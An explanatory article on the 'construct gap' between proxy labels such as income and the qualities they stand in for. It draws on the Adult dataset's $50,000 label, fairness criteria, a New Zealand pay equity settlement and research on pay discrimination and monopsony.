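# The construct gap in machine-learning labels: how income and merit measured by proxy lead to biased predictions

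## What a construct gap is

A construct gap is the systematic difference between a quality people want to measure, such as merit, medical need or economic contribution, and the recorded outcome they use in its place. A machine-learning model trained on the recorded outcome learns to predict that outcome rather than the quality itself. When the gap is wider for some groups than for others, the predictions are unfair to people whose records understate their merit, need or contribution.

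Kristine Bartlett's wage is a clear example of a construct gap. Bartlett had worked for 24 years in a rest home in Lower Hutt, New Zealand, for barely more than the minimum wage. In April 2017 the NZ Herald reported that her pay would rise from about $15.75 an hour to $23.50 on 1 July, and to $27 within five years. The rise came from a government settlement for about 55,000 care workers, most of them women, with increases of roughly 15 to 49 percent depending on qualifications and experience, according to RNZ's *Govt settles historic pay equity case* (2017). On a forty-hour week the three rates come to about $32,800, $48,900 and $56,200 a year. If a database recorded only whether a carer on those rates earned more than 50,000 New Zealand dollars, the label would therefore have changed from no to yes even though the work was the same.

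Nobody established which rate, if any, matched the worth of the work. The Court of Appeal had ruled only that the claim could go ahead under the Equal Pay Act 1972, and the government then chose to settle with the unions (*Pay equity and violence against women; draft legislation will affect future claims*, from NZFVC, a New Zealand clearinghouse for research on family violence). The question is still political. Gleason (2026), in *Pay equity's back in the spotlight for the election*, describes how the governing coalition tightened the law on such claims in 2025 and cancelled dozens that were under way. Even without a settled answer, at least one of the two rates misstated the value of Bartlett's work for the residents, because the wage rose by half between 30 June and 1 July and that value did not.

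Social scientists use the word construct for a quality, such as the value of someone's work, that people reason about and act on but cannot observe directly. It is usually written Y*. The label, written Y, is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It is a proxy label when it stands in for a construct that nobody recorded or could record. The construct gap is the systematic part of the difference between Y and Y*. For a numerical label, one can picture it as the average of Y − Y* within a group. One label often used in fairness research is whether an American adult earned more than $50,000 a year. Another common label is past health spending, used as a stand-in for medical need.

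### What a model learns from a label

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from examples. Each example pairs some features of a person, X (age, occupation, hours worked), with that person's label, Y, and the algorithm searches for a function of the features whose outputs come close to the labels. If closeness is measured by squared error, the best function is E[Y | X = x], the average label among people with features x (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023). The *Classification* chapter of their book, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compares this function to a lookup table in which one enters the features and reads off the average outcome.

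This procedure never uses Y*. A model trained on New Zealand wages from before July 2017 would have predicted low pay for an experienced carer, and the prediction would have been correct. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. Such a model would output $15.75 for Bartlett's wage, but the concern about what her work was worth would remain, so more data and better algorithms can't address it.

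### The assumptions inside a proxy

Anyone who adopts a proxy label makes assumptions about how it relates to the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) proposes writing these assumptions down as a measurement model, a statistical model used in the social sciences to link a construct to things people can observe. Its simplest example uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Let s be a person's status, i their actual income and î their recorded income. Setting status equal to recorded income (s = î) requires two separate assumptions.

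One model of how status (s) relates to income (i) is s = i, which treats them as the same quantity. This is a very strong assumption because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation, which all affect status. It would rate the status of an artist with a fortune and a small income far too low. It also assumes that every extra dollar adds the same amount of status for everyone. Jacobs and Wallach mention other models. If i = 4 × s², a person needs four times the income to have twice the status. If income instead varies at random around s, two people of equal status can earn different amounts. Income records alone cannot show which model is right because they do not include s.

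The other assumption is that î = i, meaning that the record contains no errors. Jacobs and Wallach take their counterexample from a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account over a rolling month. A claimant who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the system cut the benefit accordingly.

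In Bartlett's case, an audit of the rest home's payroll could have confirmed every payslip without revealing the gap, which lay entirely in inferring contribution from income. Jacobs (2021) gives a hiring example in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, in which a firm measures "employee quality" by a person's average salary over the past three years. Even if every salary is recorded correctly, the measure will turn existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into differences in "quality".

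Few teams write any of this down, but taking a column of data as the target is already a measurement model in practice, as Guerdan and colleagues point out. They list several published methods for combining human and machine judgement that assume Y* = Y without further argument. Guerdan and colleagues also separate the work into a measurement step, in which developers decide what will stand for the construct, and a prediction step, in which developers train a model to predict that proxy. Tests on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training, can check the prediction step but not the measurement step, because Y* is missing from those examples too.

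### Random error and group-dependent error

No measurement is exact, and much of the error does little harm. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show why. If someone measures a person n times with an ordinary ruler, each reading equals the true height plus an error, and as long as the errors average zero, the mean of the readings closes in on the true height as n grows. Something similar happens in training, where the model in effect averages over many people with like features. (For yes-or-no labels random mistakes do cost something: they pull predicted probabilities towards one half.)

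Now suppose the heights come from dating profiles. Toma and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that both men and women overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging over a million profiles would give a very precise estimate of the difference between men and women, but the estimate would be too large. This error is group-dependent, meaning that its average size or direction differs between groups. A uniform gap would be less of a problem for fairness. If every profile overstated height by exactly three centimetres, the ranking would still be correct, and a rule that picked the tallest tenth would pick the same people as it would using their true heights.

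The two sorts of error can occur together. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a firm that wants good employees and trains a model on performance reviews. For some demographic groups, the reviews are both a noisier signal of an employee's quality and skewed downwards. Collecting more reviews per employee would reduce the noise but not the skew.

### Two problems that resemble a construct gap

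A construct gap differs from an unrepresentative sample. If a training set contains few care workers, or only those from one city, a model may predict badly for the rest, and the remedy is to collect more examples. A construct gap remains even when the data include everyone. The tax records of every worker in New Zealand would have included Bartlett and all her colleagues, each at the old rate. A related problem, which researchers call selective labels, arises when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing. In a construct gap, the labels are recorded but misleading.

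The input features are the other source of confusion. A model is often not neutral even after its developers delete the columns for race and sex, though many people expect it to be, because the remaining features can carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these redundant encodings. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* uses the example of ZIP codes, which partly indicate a person's race in the United States. Features that are each only weakly related to sex, such as visits to particular websites, can together identify it quite accurately.

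The word "proxy" can be confusing because people use it for both inputs and targets. A ZIP code can be an input that acts as a proxy for race, while a salary is a proxy for merit when it is used as the target. An input can also mismeasure the construct it is meant to capture. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which models this kind of error separately from label bias, gives the example of a lender who judges job stability by days worked in the past three years, a measure that counts against women who took maternity leave. A developer could correct that feature and remove all information about sex and race from the inputs, but the labels would stay the same.

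### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a measure captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. Four are enough for judging labels, and income as a measure of status illustrates each.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Income falls short as a measure of status because it omits wealth, education and occupation. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other validated measures of the same construct. One could test it by comparing income with a fuller index of status and examining the people on whom the two disagree. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure is related to other constructs only as much as the construct it measures is. Status is somewhat related to gender and more closely related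 to race in the United States, so an income measure that matched gender perfectly, or had no relation to race, would be suspect. *Predictive validity* is how well a measure predicts related things that did not go into it. Income, for example, should predict what people buy, at least near the top and bottom of the scale.

Convergent validity is easy to overrate. Pension contributions agree closely with salaries, but only because employers calculate them from salaries, so the agreement is no evidence that either one measures merit. Predictive validity is the degree to which a label correlates with other things that the construct should correlate with. It differs from the accuracy that machine-learning papers usually report, which is how well a model predicts the label for new people.

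### Base rates and fairness criteria

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the positive label. Two standard criteria for a fair classifier can conflict when base rates differ between groups. Here, A is group membership, and Ŷ = 1 is a decision to select someone.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the same selection rate among those with the positive label:

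Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

If two groups of 100 applicants have 60 and 30 positive labels, a model that predicts every label correctly selects 60 people from the first group and 30 from the second. It satisfies equal opportunity because it selects everyone with a positive label, but it violates demographic parity. Selecting 45 from each group would restore parity, but even the most accurate way of doing so would reject 15 people with positive labels in the first group and accept 15 with negative labels in the second. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect predictor. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives the same reason for preferring criteria that take the outcome into account.

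The argument is sound if Y is what the decision-maker cares about. Hardt and colleagues say that they treat Y as the true outcome, and their main example, whether a borrower defaults, is close to what a lender wants to know. Equal opportunity is meant to protect people who truly qualify, but its formula counts only people with Y = 1, so it leaves out a capable worker whose label is wrongly negative. The score on the criterion then inherits the bias of the label, as *The Fragility of Fairness* puts it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more broadly that an algorithm can pass group fairness tests while predicting the wrong quantity. Demographic parity avoids this particular problem because it does not use Y.

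### Other names for the gap

"Construct gap" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, but the literature has several related concepts. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish a construct space, which holds the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from an observed space, which holds what an institution can measure. For example, a college may care about an applicant's grit but have only a questionnaire score. They define distortion as how much the distances between people change from one space to the other, and they show that proposals for fair algorithms depend on opposed assumptions about this distortion. Their construct space consists mainly of the features used to make a decision, whereas a construct gap concerns the target of prediction.

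The most common name for a construct gap is label bias. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies the term to labels that are systematically incorrect in ways that differ across sensitive groups, and *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) writes the label as the true value plus a term B whose average can differ by group. The name covers two different situations. In one, an annotator outlines an object in an image badly, and a more careful annotator could correct the mistake. In the other, the label is recorded accurately, as Bartlett's wage was, so more careful recording would not help. *The Fragility of Fairness* uses "proxy label bias" for cases like hers.

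Guerdan and colleagues use the broader term "target variable bias" for five ways a label can differ from the outcome decision-makers care about. One of these, outcome measurement error, is a systematic difference between Y* and Y, and it corresponds to a construct gap. The other four (selective labels, selection bias, intervention effects and confounding) arise when the decision a model informs also affects the outcome. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the patient's medical costs while improving their health.

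## The "earns more than $50,000" label in the Adult dataset

The Adult dataset covers 48,842 Americans in a 1994 government survey, and the outcome to predict is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers have tested their methods on Adult more than on any other dataset. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted 118 uses of it across 558 articles on algorithmic fairness, against 81 for COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida, and 35 for German Credit, a set of bank loans from the 1970s. Several authors have interpreted the label as something other than income, such as a loan approval or a successful job application, and the size of the construct gap depends on the interpretation.

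### Where the label came from

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker created Adult as a benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing algorithms, and donated it to a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, on 30 April 1996. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours a week and had an adjusted gross income above $100. Each row has 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex.

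The documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Twenty-five years later, *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the rows to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that also supplies the official unemployment figures. The income questions belong to an annual supplement.

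The earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding and colleagues know of is from 2009, by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, who chose the dataset partly because it includes sensitive attributes such as race and sex. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues used it in a widely cited paper on changing the representation of data to achieve demographic parity. Two popular software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, later included it as a standard example, and by 2021 more than 300 fairness papers had used it. Fabris and colleagues think the early papers made Adult famous, which gave later researchers a clear incentive to test new methods on it.

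### What the label records

The income figures are what people told the survey's interviewers, and Fabris and colleagues note that the Census Bureau has long worried that people under-report their income in household surveys. It is also not certain which income the label refers to. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for a closely related dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)*, Adult's label came from a field for adjusted gross income, while the related dataset uses total personal income. Adjusted gross income is a tax term for income after certain deductions. Someone with a total income of $52,000 and $3,000 in deductions would be above $50,000 by total income but below it by adjusted gross income.

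Other defects affect the features more than the label. The Census Bureau capped recorded capital gains at $99,999 to protect the identities of the richest respondents, but anyone who reached the cap would almost certainly have earned more than $50,000 anyway. About 7% of the rows have missing values. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in machine-learning software, nevertheless treats Adult as one of several benchmarks that need no further cleaning.

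Turning income into a yes or no discards much of the information. Incomes of $51,000 and $500,000 get the same label, as do $49,000 and $5,000. The label also mixes a person's rate of pay with the number of hours they work. Someone who earns $30 an hour for 25 hours a week makes $39,000 a year and is labeled no, while someone who earns $20 an hour for 50 hours a week makes $52,000 and is labeled yes.

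Adult omits much of what determines income. *Causal Humility* (2026), which uses Adult to show how different causal methods suggest different explanations of the same data, lists discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education and jobs among the influences that the dataset does not directly represent. Becker's filter also excludes anyone without paid hours, such as full-time parents.

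### Where the $50,000 cut falls

Adult doesn't give incomes in dollars, so nobody could use it to test how much the choice of $50,000 matters. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey, which has more than 400 variables. Adult's documentation names none of them, so they matched one column at a time, accepting a variable only if every row of Adult had an exact match on it and on all the variables they had already identified. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns (14 features and the label). Of the other two, country of origin matched almost perfectly, and the survey weights had no exact counterpart. Their version has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, and gives each person's income in dollars.

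In 1994, the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the original Adult data, and it correctly classified 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. They call the higher accuracy for these two groups unusual, because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

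Higher accuracy does not show that the predictions are fair. Even a rule that answers "no" for everybody has an accuracy equal to the share of people below the income threshold, which follows from the percentiles.

| Group | Share above $50,000 | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Accuracy of the logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24% | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 12% | 88% | 91.4% |
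| Women | 11% | 89% | 92.7% |

The model beats this rule by nine percentage points overall but by less than four for women and for Black people. Most of its accuracy for these two groups comes from how few of their members earned more than $50,000.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how errors differ between groups. Ding and colleagues trained a stronger model on the rebuilt data, one that combines many small decision trees. It correctly identified 58.0% of the white people who earned more than $50,000 but only 46.5% of the Black people who did. Equal opportunity compares these two rates, so by that criterion the model favours white people.

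They then raised the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each value. Accuracy and the violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity all varied substantially. They also tried correcting the models by changing the data before training, constraining the training, or adjusting the decisions afterwards. Meeting either fairness criterion reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. When they enforced demographic parity during training, the violation of equal opportunity kept growing as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, so few people had a positive label that wide margins of error made the methods hard to compare on equal opportunity.

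Every run used the same people and incomes. Anyone who treats the label as a measure of merit or creditworthiness therefore has to explain why that quality begins at $50,000 rather than $25,000. The choice of threshold also affects how large a trade-off a fairness method appears to require.

### What researchers have taken the label to stand for

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) interprets an income above $50,000 as an accepted loan and a lower income as a rejection. In its scenario, a bank deletes the gender column from Adult, trains a decision tree to predict income, and lends to people predicted to earn more than $50,000. The bank wants to be sure that gender does not indirectly affect its decisions. The paper's method shows that the tree first splits people on relationship status, which largely reveals gender because two of its values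 are "husband" and "wife". A repair step then reduces the influence of that split. People must judge whether each use of a gender-linked feature is acceptable, but nobody in the scenario has to judge whether income is an acceptable target.

Lenders record the loans they accept, so one could test convergent validity by comparing incomes with real lending decisions. Adult contains no loans, but Datta and colleagues also use a small Japanese dataset from 1992 that contains credit decisions and an expert's rules for making them. One rule denies credit to unemployed, unmarried women, and a comment in the file describes it as discriminatory. Even an accurate record of accepted loans can therefore be a poor measure of who would have repaid.

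Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, use Adult as "realistic material" for studying how banks assess credit risk because, they argue, banks use similar machine-learning procedures to assess their clients. They call a high income a positive decision. They openly acknowledge the bias in the data, which is the subject of their paper.

Similar procedures do not give the label content validity, though. Credit risk is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay a particular loan. Income affects it, but so do existing debts, savings, past repayments and the size of the loan, and Adult records none of these. A person who earns $45,000 and borrows $2,000 may well be a safer customer than one who earns $60,000 and borrows $50,000. German Credit comes closer, since its label is whether a borrower paid every instalment on time. But it covers only people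 to whom the bank had already granted a loan, and Fabris and colleagues explain that a coding error makes it impossible to recover the borrowers' sex. The most natural test of a measure of credit risk is predictive validity, which here means checking whether people above the $50,000 threshold default less often than people below it. Adult cannot be used for this test because it contains no loan data.

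In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) build a simulated lender whose decisions change the population's wealth over time. They first train a logistic regression on Adult to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using age, years of education, weekly hours, and capital gains and losses. Anyone with a predicted probability of at least one half counts as creditworthy. The same prediction sets each person's starting wealth, between $10,000 and $200,000.

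Palit and colleagues use a separate rule to set the risk of default, based on each person's wealth rank within their sex. The poorest man and the poorest woman each have a 25% risk, the richest of each sex have a 5% risk, and everyone else is evenly spaced in between. The average is therefore 15% for both sexes. At the simulator's interest rate, a loan is profitable if the risk is below about 15.3%, so a lender who knew the true risks would approve the safest 51% of each sex.

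This makes it possible to compare the label with the truth, which real data rarely allow. A man and a woman who are each wealthier than 85% of their own sex both have an 8% risk of default. If, for illustration, a fifth of the men and a tenth of the women have a predicted chance of at least one half, the man counts as creditworthy and the woman does not. The error clearly favors men, because they start out about $13,200 wealthier on average, which corresponds to a predicted chance about seven percentage points higher. Inside the simulator, the label fails on discriminant validity because it is related to sex, while the average risk of default is not.

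Palit and colleagues use the label to measure equal opportunity. They find that a lender who pursues equal opportunity ends up with a wealth gap between men and women over twenty times as large as one who targets the gap directly. They attribute this to men starting out richer and so applying for more loans, which may be right. But their lender equalised approvals among people with high predicted incomes rather than among people likely to repay, so the experiment is not a clean test of equal opportunity.

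The most recent of these readings is also the furthest from income. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) treats an income above $50,000 as the decision to advance a candidate in a hiring process. By that definition, 30.4% of the men in Adult and 10.9% of the women advance. Barach trains a logistic regression on these outcomes to stand in for a company's screening software, then audits it by resetting a candidate's sex, race and age group to those of the favoured group and checking whether the decision changes.

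Income has weak content validity as a measure of suitability for a job. A hiring decision concerns one job, while Adult puts people from every occupation on a single scale. A nursery that screened applicants by this label would advance a well-paid salesman and reject a skilled but low-paid nursery teacher.

One could test convergent validity by comparing incomes with supervisors' ratings or work samples within one occupation, but Adult contains neither. Discriminant validity looks poor. Men have the positive label 2.8 times as often as women, and a claim that they are suitable for jobs 2.8 times as often would need strong evidence. Barach describes the difference as a historical disparity that a model will learn, and does not argue that men are suitable that much more often. The paper discusses construct validity only for its own measure of biased decisions.

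The Oracle Test's perfect model would advance women at 36% of the rate for men. For the logistic regression, the figure is about 8%. Reversing every decision the audit flags raises it to about 45%. Barach attributes the remaining difference to the correlation of education and working hours with sex and race. The label also contributes, because the model learned from people's incomes how much weight to give education and hours.

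### The case for using the label anyway

These objections don't apply when the label is used only as a record of income, because that use requires no inference from income to another quality. The only remaining gap is error in recording income. Under-reporting changes the label only for people whose true income is just above $50,000, and it biases comparisons between groups only if some groups under-report more than others.

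If the label is read plainly, as a record of income, few people need the prediction. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived and see little social use in predicting income from facts such as education and marital status. They class the task in COMPAS as realistic, because courts do want to know who will reoffend. But while the Adult label is fairly accurate, the COMPAS label is misleading, because it records whether the police arrested someone again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of whether large language models can reduce bias, lists income prediction among "fairness-critical decision domains", next to credit scoring and the risk of reoffending. But predicting that a person has a high income affects them only if someone uses the prediction to decide something else, such as whether to offer a loan or a job, and the label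 then has to measure something more than income.

A second defence is that people who develop fairness methods need only a realistic test bed. Ding and colleagues distinguish between using census data to study inequality, as social scientists do, and using it to compare algorithms, which is their own purpose. Fabris and colleagues see the basic merit of the popular datasets as coming from real human processes, including protected attributes, and having different base rates for different groups. Those properties are hard to invent convincingly. The meaning of the label makes no difference to whether a method can equalise selection rates. Similarly, Datta and colleagues could show that their method detects hidden uses of gender, and Barach could show that the audit finds decisions that depend on sex, whatever income is taken to represent.

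This defence is sound, but it does not cover every result that researchers report. When a paper finds that a fairness method lowers accuracy by two points, the loss is in predicting income. It is a loss in choosing good borrowers or employees only if the label identifies them. Similarly, equal opportunity on Adult protects people who earn more than $50,000, and it protects good borrowers or employees only if they are the same people. The experiment with varying the income threshold gives another reason for caution, because a method's loss of accuracy at $50,000 can differ greatly from its loss at $25,000. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards broad claims about the real world that rest on experiments with these datasets, and that seems right.

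### The newer census datasets

Ding and colleagues also released a replacement, a software package called folktables that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and people are legally required to answer it. The 2018 version of the main task, ACSIncome, includes 1,664,500 people. Other tasks are to predict whether someone has public health insurance, has stayed at the same address for a year, has a job, or travels more than 20 minutes to work.

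ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that researchers can use it in place of Adult, but the two labels differ. ACSIncome uses total personal income, and by 2018 about 37% of the people in its data were above the threshold, compared with 24% in Adult.

The newer ACSIncome dataset has not replaced Adult. Besides the 2025 and 2026 papers already mentioned, *FairRF* (2026), which searches for models that balance accuracy and fairness, uses Adult with the original $50,000 cutoff. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on synthetic data that protect privacy, uses both datasets. These papers are too few to show how common each dataset is.

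The newer data make it easy to change the threshold. *Where to Intervene?* moves it to the median, about $38,000. Fairlearn's *ACS Income* gives income in dollars and lets the user choose the threshold. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) drops the threshold and predicts the logarithm of income. These changes deal with the arbitrary threshold, but the target is still income. A lender or employer who took the dollar amount as a measure of creditworthiness or talent would face the same construct gap as one who used the yes-or-no label.

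The racial difference in errors also persisted with newer and larger data. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, the model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners in the 1994 data, and 66.5% and 51.7% in the 2018 data. The difference grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points, although the newer dataset was about 32 times as large. They attribute this to persistent inequality in society, which the data reflect.

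ACSIncome also keeps a version of Becker's filter, since it leaves out people who report no working hours or an income of $100 or less. In *Smallset Timelines*, Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022) tested the filter's effect on the 2015 data for California. With the filter and a cut at $36,000, 43.8% of women were above the cut. Without the filter, at the same cut, the figure fell to 29.4%. Across the four combinations of filter and cut that they tried, the violation of demographic parity also changed significantly in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. The base rate for women therefore depends heavily on whether the data include women without paid work, and Adult has excluded them since 1996.

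## How unequal pay enters an income label

Economists usually define a worker's contribution as the value of the extra output a firm produces because that person works there. Pay can be less than that value. If an engineer contributes as much as the man at the next desk but earns $8,000 a year less, her income understates her contribution relative to his. If firms instead unfairly refuse to hire her as an engineer and she works at a supermarket till, her income may match her contribution there fairly well, but their refusal has reduced what she contributes.

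The till job creates no construct gap if Y* is what people actually contribute, because the cashier's label is then right. But an employer looking for engineers would want to know what she could contribute given an equal chance, and if Y* is defined that way, her label is badly wrong.

### How large the differences in pay are

The Census Bureau still bases its yearly income report, most recently *Income in the United States* (2026), on the survey supplement that Adult came from. Women who worked full time all year earned nearly 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2025, up from less than 81 cents in 2024, as Rugaber (2026) reports in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*. Median Black household income was $59,980, about 62% of the $96,710 median for White households.

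A separate official series covers the weekly pay of full-time employees. In the third quarter of 2026, the median was $1,127 for women and $1,352 for men, a ratio of 83.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). When the series began in 1979, women made 62 cents for every dollar men made, and that figure peaked at 85 cents in 2023. *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (USAFacts, 2026) charts the whole period. The last column of this table divides each group's median for women by the median for White men.

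| Group | Men, per week | Women, per week | Women as a share of men in the group | Women as a share of White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $1,394 | $1,137 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Black | $1,040 | $994 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| Asian | $1,841 | $1,506 | 81.8% | 108.0% |
| Hispanic (any race) | $1,028 | $919 | 89.4% | 65.9% |

Comparing women's pay only with that of men in their own racial group can mislead. Black women appear close to parity only because Black men earn about three quarters of what White men earn.

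Over 52 weeks, the median Hispanic woman in full-time work makes about $47,800 and the median Hispanic man about $53,500, so a $50,000 cutoff would give them different income labels. These raw medians don't compare people who do the same work or show why the earnings differ.

### Discrimination at the point of hiring

Employers who reject qualified applicants because of their race or sex push them towards longer job searches and worse jobs. Ordinary pay data can't isolate the effect of this discrimination, because rejected applicants may differ from accepted ones in ways the data omit. Researchers avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications.

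Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. In every pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They assigned the names at random, along with sex, age and other characteristics, so a consistent difference in responses between Black and White names has to come from how employers reacted to the names.

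Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or one lost contact for roughly every 48 applications. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than about 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies clearly favoured men and others favoured women.

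The experiment recorded whether employers contacted applicants, but not whether they hired them or what they paid. How much income these applicants would lose depends on which firms discriminate. If only a few do, applicants may find equally good work elsewhere, as the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1950s. If the most biased firms also pay best, the loss is larger. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at more profitable companies, which may mean a smaller income loss if those companies also pay more. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs, so it did not measure discrimination in promotion.

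Discrimination in hiring mainly makes people's actual contributions to output unequal, because it puts some people in less productive jobs and leaves others without work. Income records these differences correctly, but it becomes a misleading label when a lender or employer reads it as a sign of ability.

### Employers' power to set wages

In a perfectly competitive labour market, pay would equal the value a worker adds, because a firm that paid less would lose its workers to rivals. In practice many workers stay after a pay cut, because they know of few other openings or prefer their current job's location or colleagues. Economists call the employer's resulting power over wages monopsony and measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, η. If η is 2, a firm that cuts wages by 10% loses 20% of its workforce.

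The elasticity determines how far below a worker's contribution a profit-seeking firm will set the wage. To attract one more worker, the firm has to raise the wage a little, and it must then pay the higher wage to everyone it already employs. The full cost of the extra worker is therefore w × (1 + 1/η), where w is the wage. The firm keeps hiring until that cost equals the revenue the last worker brings in, which economists call the marginal revenue product of labour, or MRPL. Rearranging gives

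w = η / (1 + η) × MRPL.

*Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of this research by Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), reports that most estimates of η lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. The formula then gives wages of 50 to 80 cents per dollar of value the worker adds, and about 67 cents at the median.

Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, directly estimated the difference between wages and value added for American manufacturing plants. An earlier draft, Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh (2019), *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market*, describes the method and uses Census Bureau records from 1976 to 2014. They used each plant's inputs and output to estimate how much an extra unit of labour raises production, and compared this with the share of revenue paid in wages. A difference between the two could mean that the firm underpays its workers or that it overcharges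 its customers. To separate these effects, they made the same comparison for materials. They assumed that a plant can buy materials freely at the going price, so a difference for materials can only come from the firm's power over customers, and they could remove that part from the figure for labour.

At the average plant, the value a worker added was 1.53 times the wage, so the worker received about 65 cents of each dollar of extra revenue. In petroleum refining and in computers and electronics, workers received less than 40 cents (Banerjee, 2022, *Measuring Employers' Market Power*). Neither industry is known for low wages, so a worker can earn a good salary and still receive a small share of the value they add. But most of the variation was between plants in the same industry, and larger employers tended to pay a smaller share.

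Unequal pay makes income an inaccurate measure of contribution. Suppose two people each add $78,000 of value a year. One works at a plant that pays 65 cents per dollar of value added and earns $50,700. The other receives 60 cents per dollar and earns $46,800. A label with a $50,000 income threshold would put them in different classes, although they contribute the same amount.

It is less clear that the error differs between groups. If every employer held back the same share, income would still rank people correctly. Yeh and colleagues measured that share by plant, not by sex or race. In Caldwell and colleagues' framework, a worker with fewer jobs to choose from responds less to a wage cut, which could plausibly make the error differ between groups. For example, a mother who has to be near a school at three o'clock has fewer options, and an employer who knows this can pay her less. But this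 is an inference from theory, and the 65-cent figure is not evidence for it.

The figure also applies only to manufacturing. Caldwell and colleagues caution against inferring actual underpayment directly from elasticities, because other forces affect wages too. A minimum wage can require a firm to pay a worker's full value even when the firm has the power to pay less, and some firms pay extra to get more effort.

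### Pay in occupations that women enter

Occupations with more women tend to pay less than others that require similar education and skill. Sociologists have two main explanations. On the devaluation view, employers value work less because women do it, so pay falls after women enter. On the queuing view, employers prefer men and men prefer well-paid work, so men take the best-paid occupations and women get those that men are leaving. On this view, pay falls before women enter.

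The explanations differ in what happens first, so data over time can help to separate them. Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, used American census data from 1950 to 2000 on employees aged 25 to 64, grouped into 164 occupations. They compared each occupation with its own long-run average to test whether an unusually high share of women in one census was followed by unusually low pay in the next. They also tested whether pay predicted the later share of women. They found substantial evidence that a rising share of women lowers pay and very little that falling pay brings women in.

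Comparing an occupation with itself over time removes the influence of anything constant about it, such as the physical strain of nursing, but not of things that change. For example, if new office machines made clerical work simpler, they might have lowered its pay and changed who did it at the same time.

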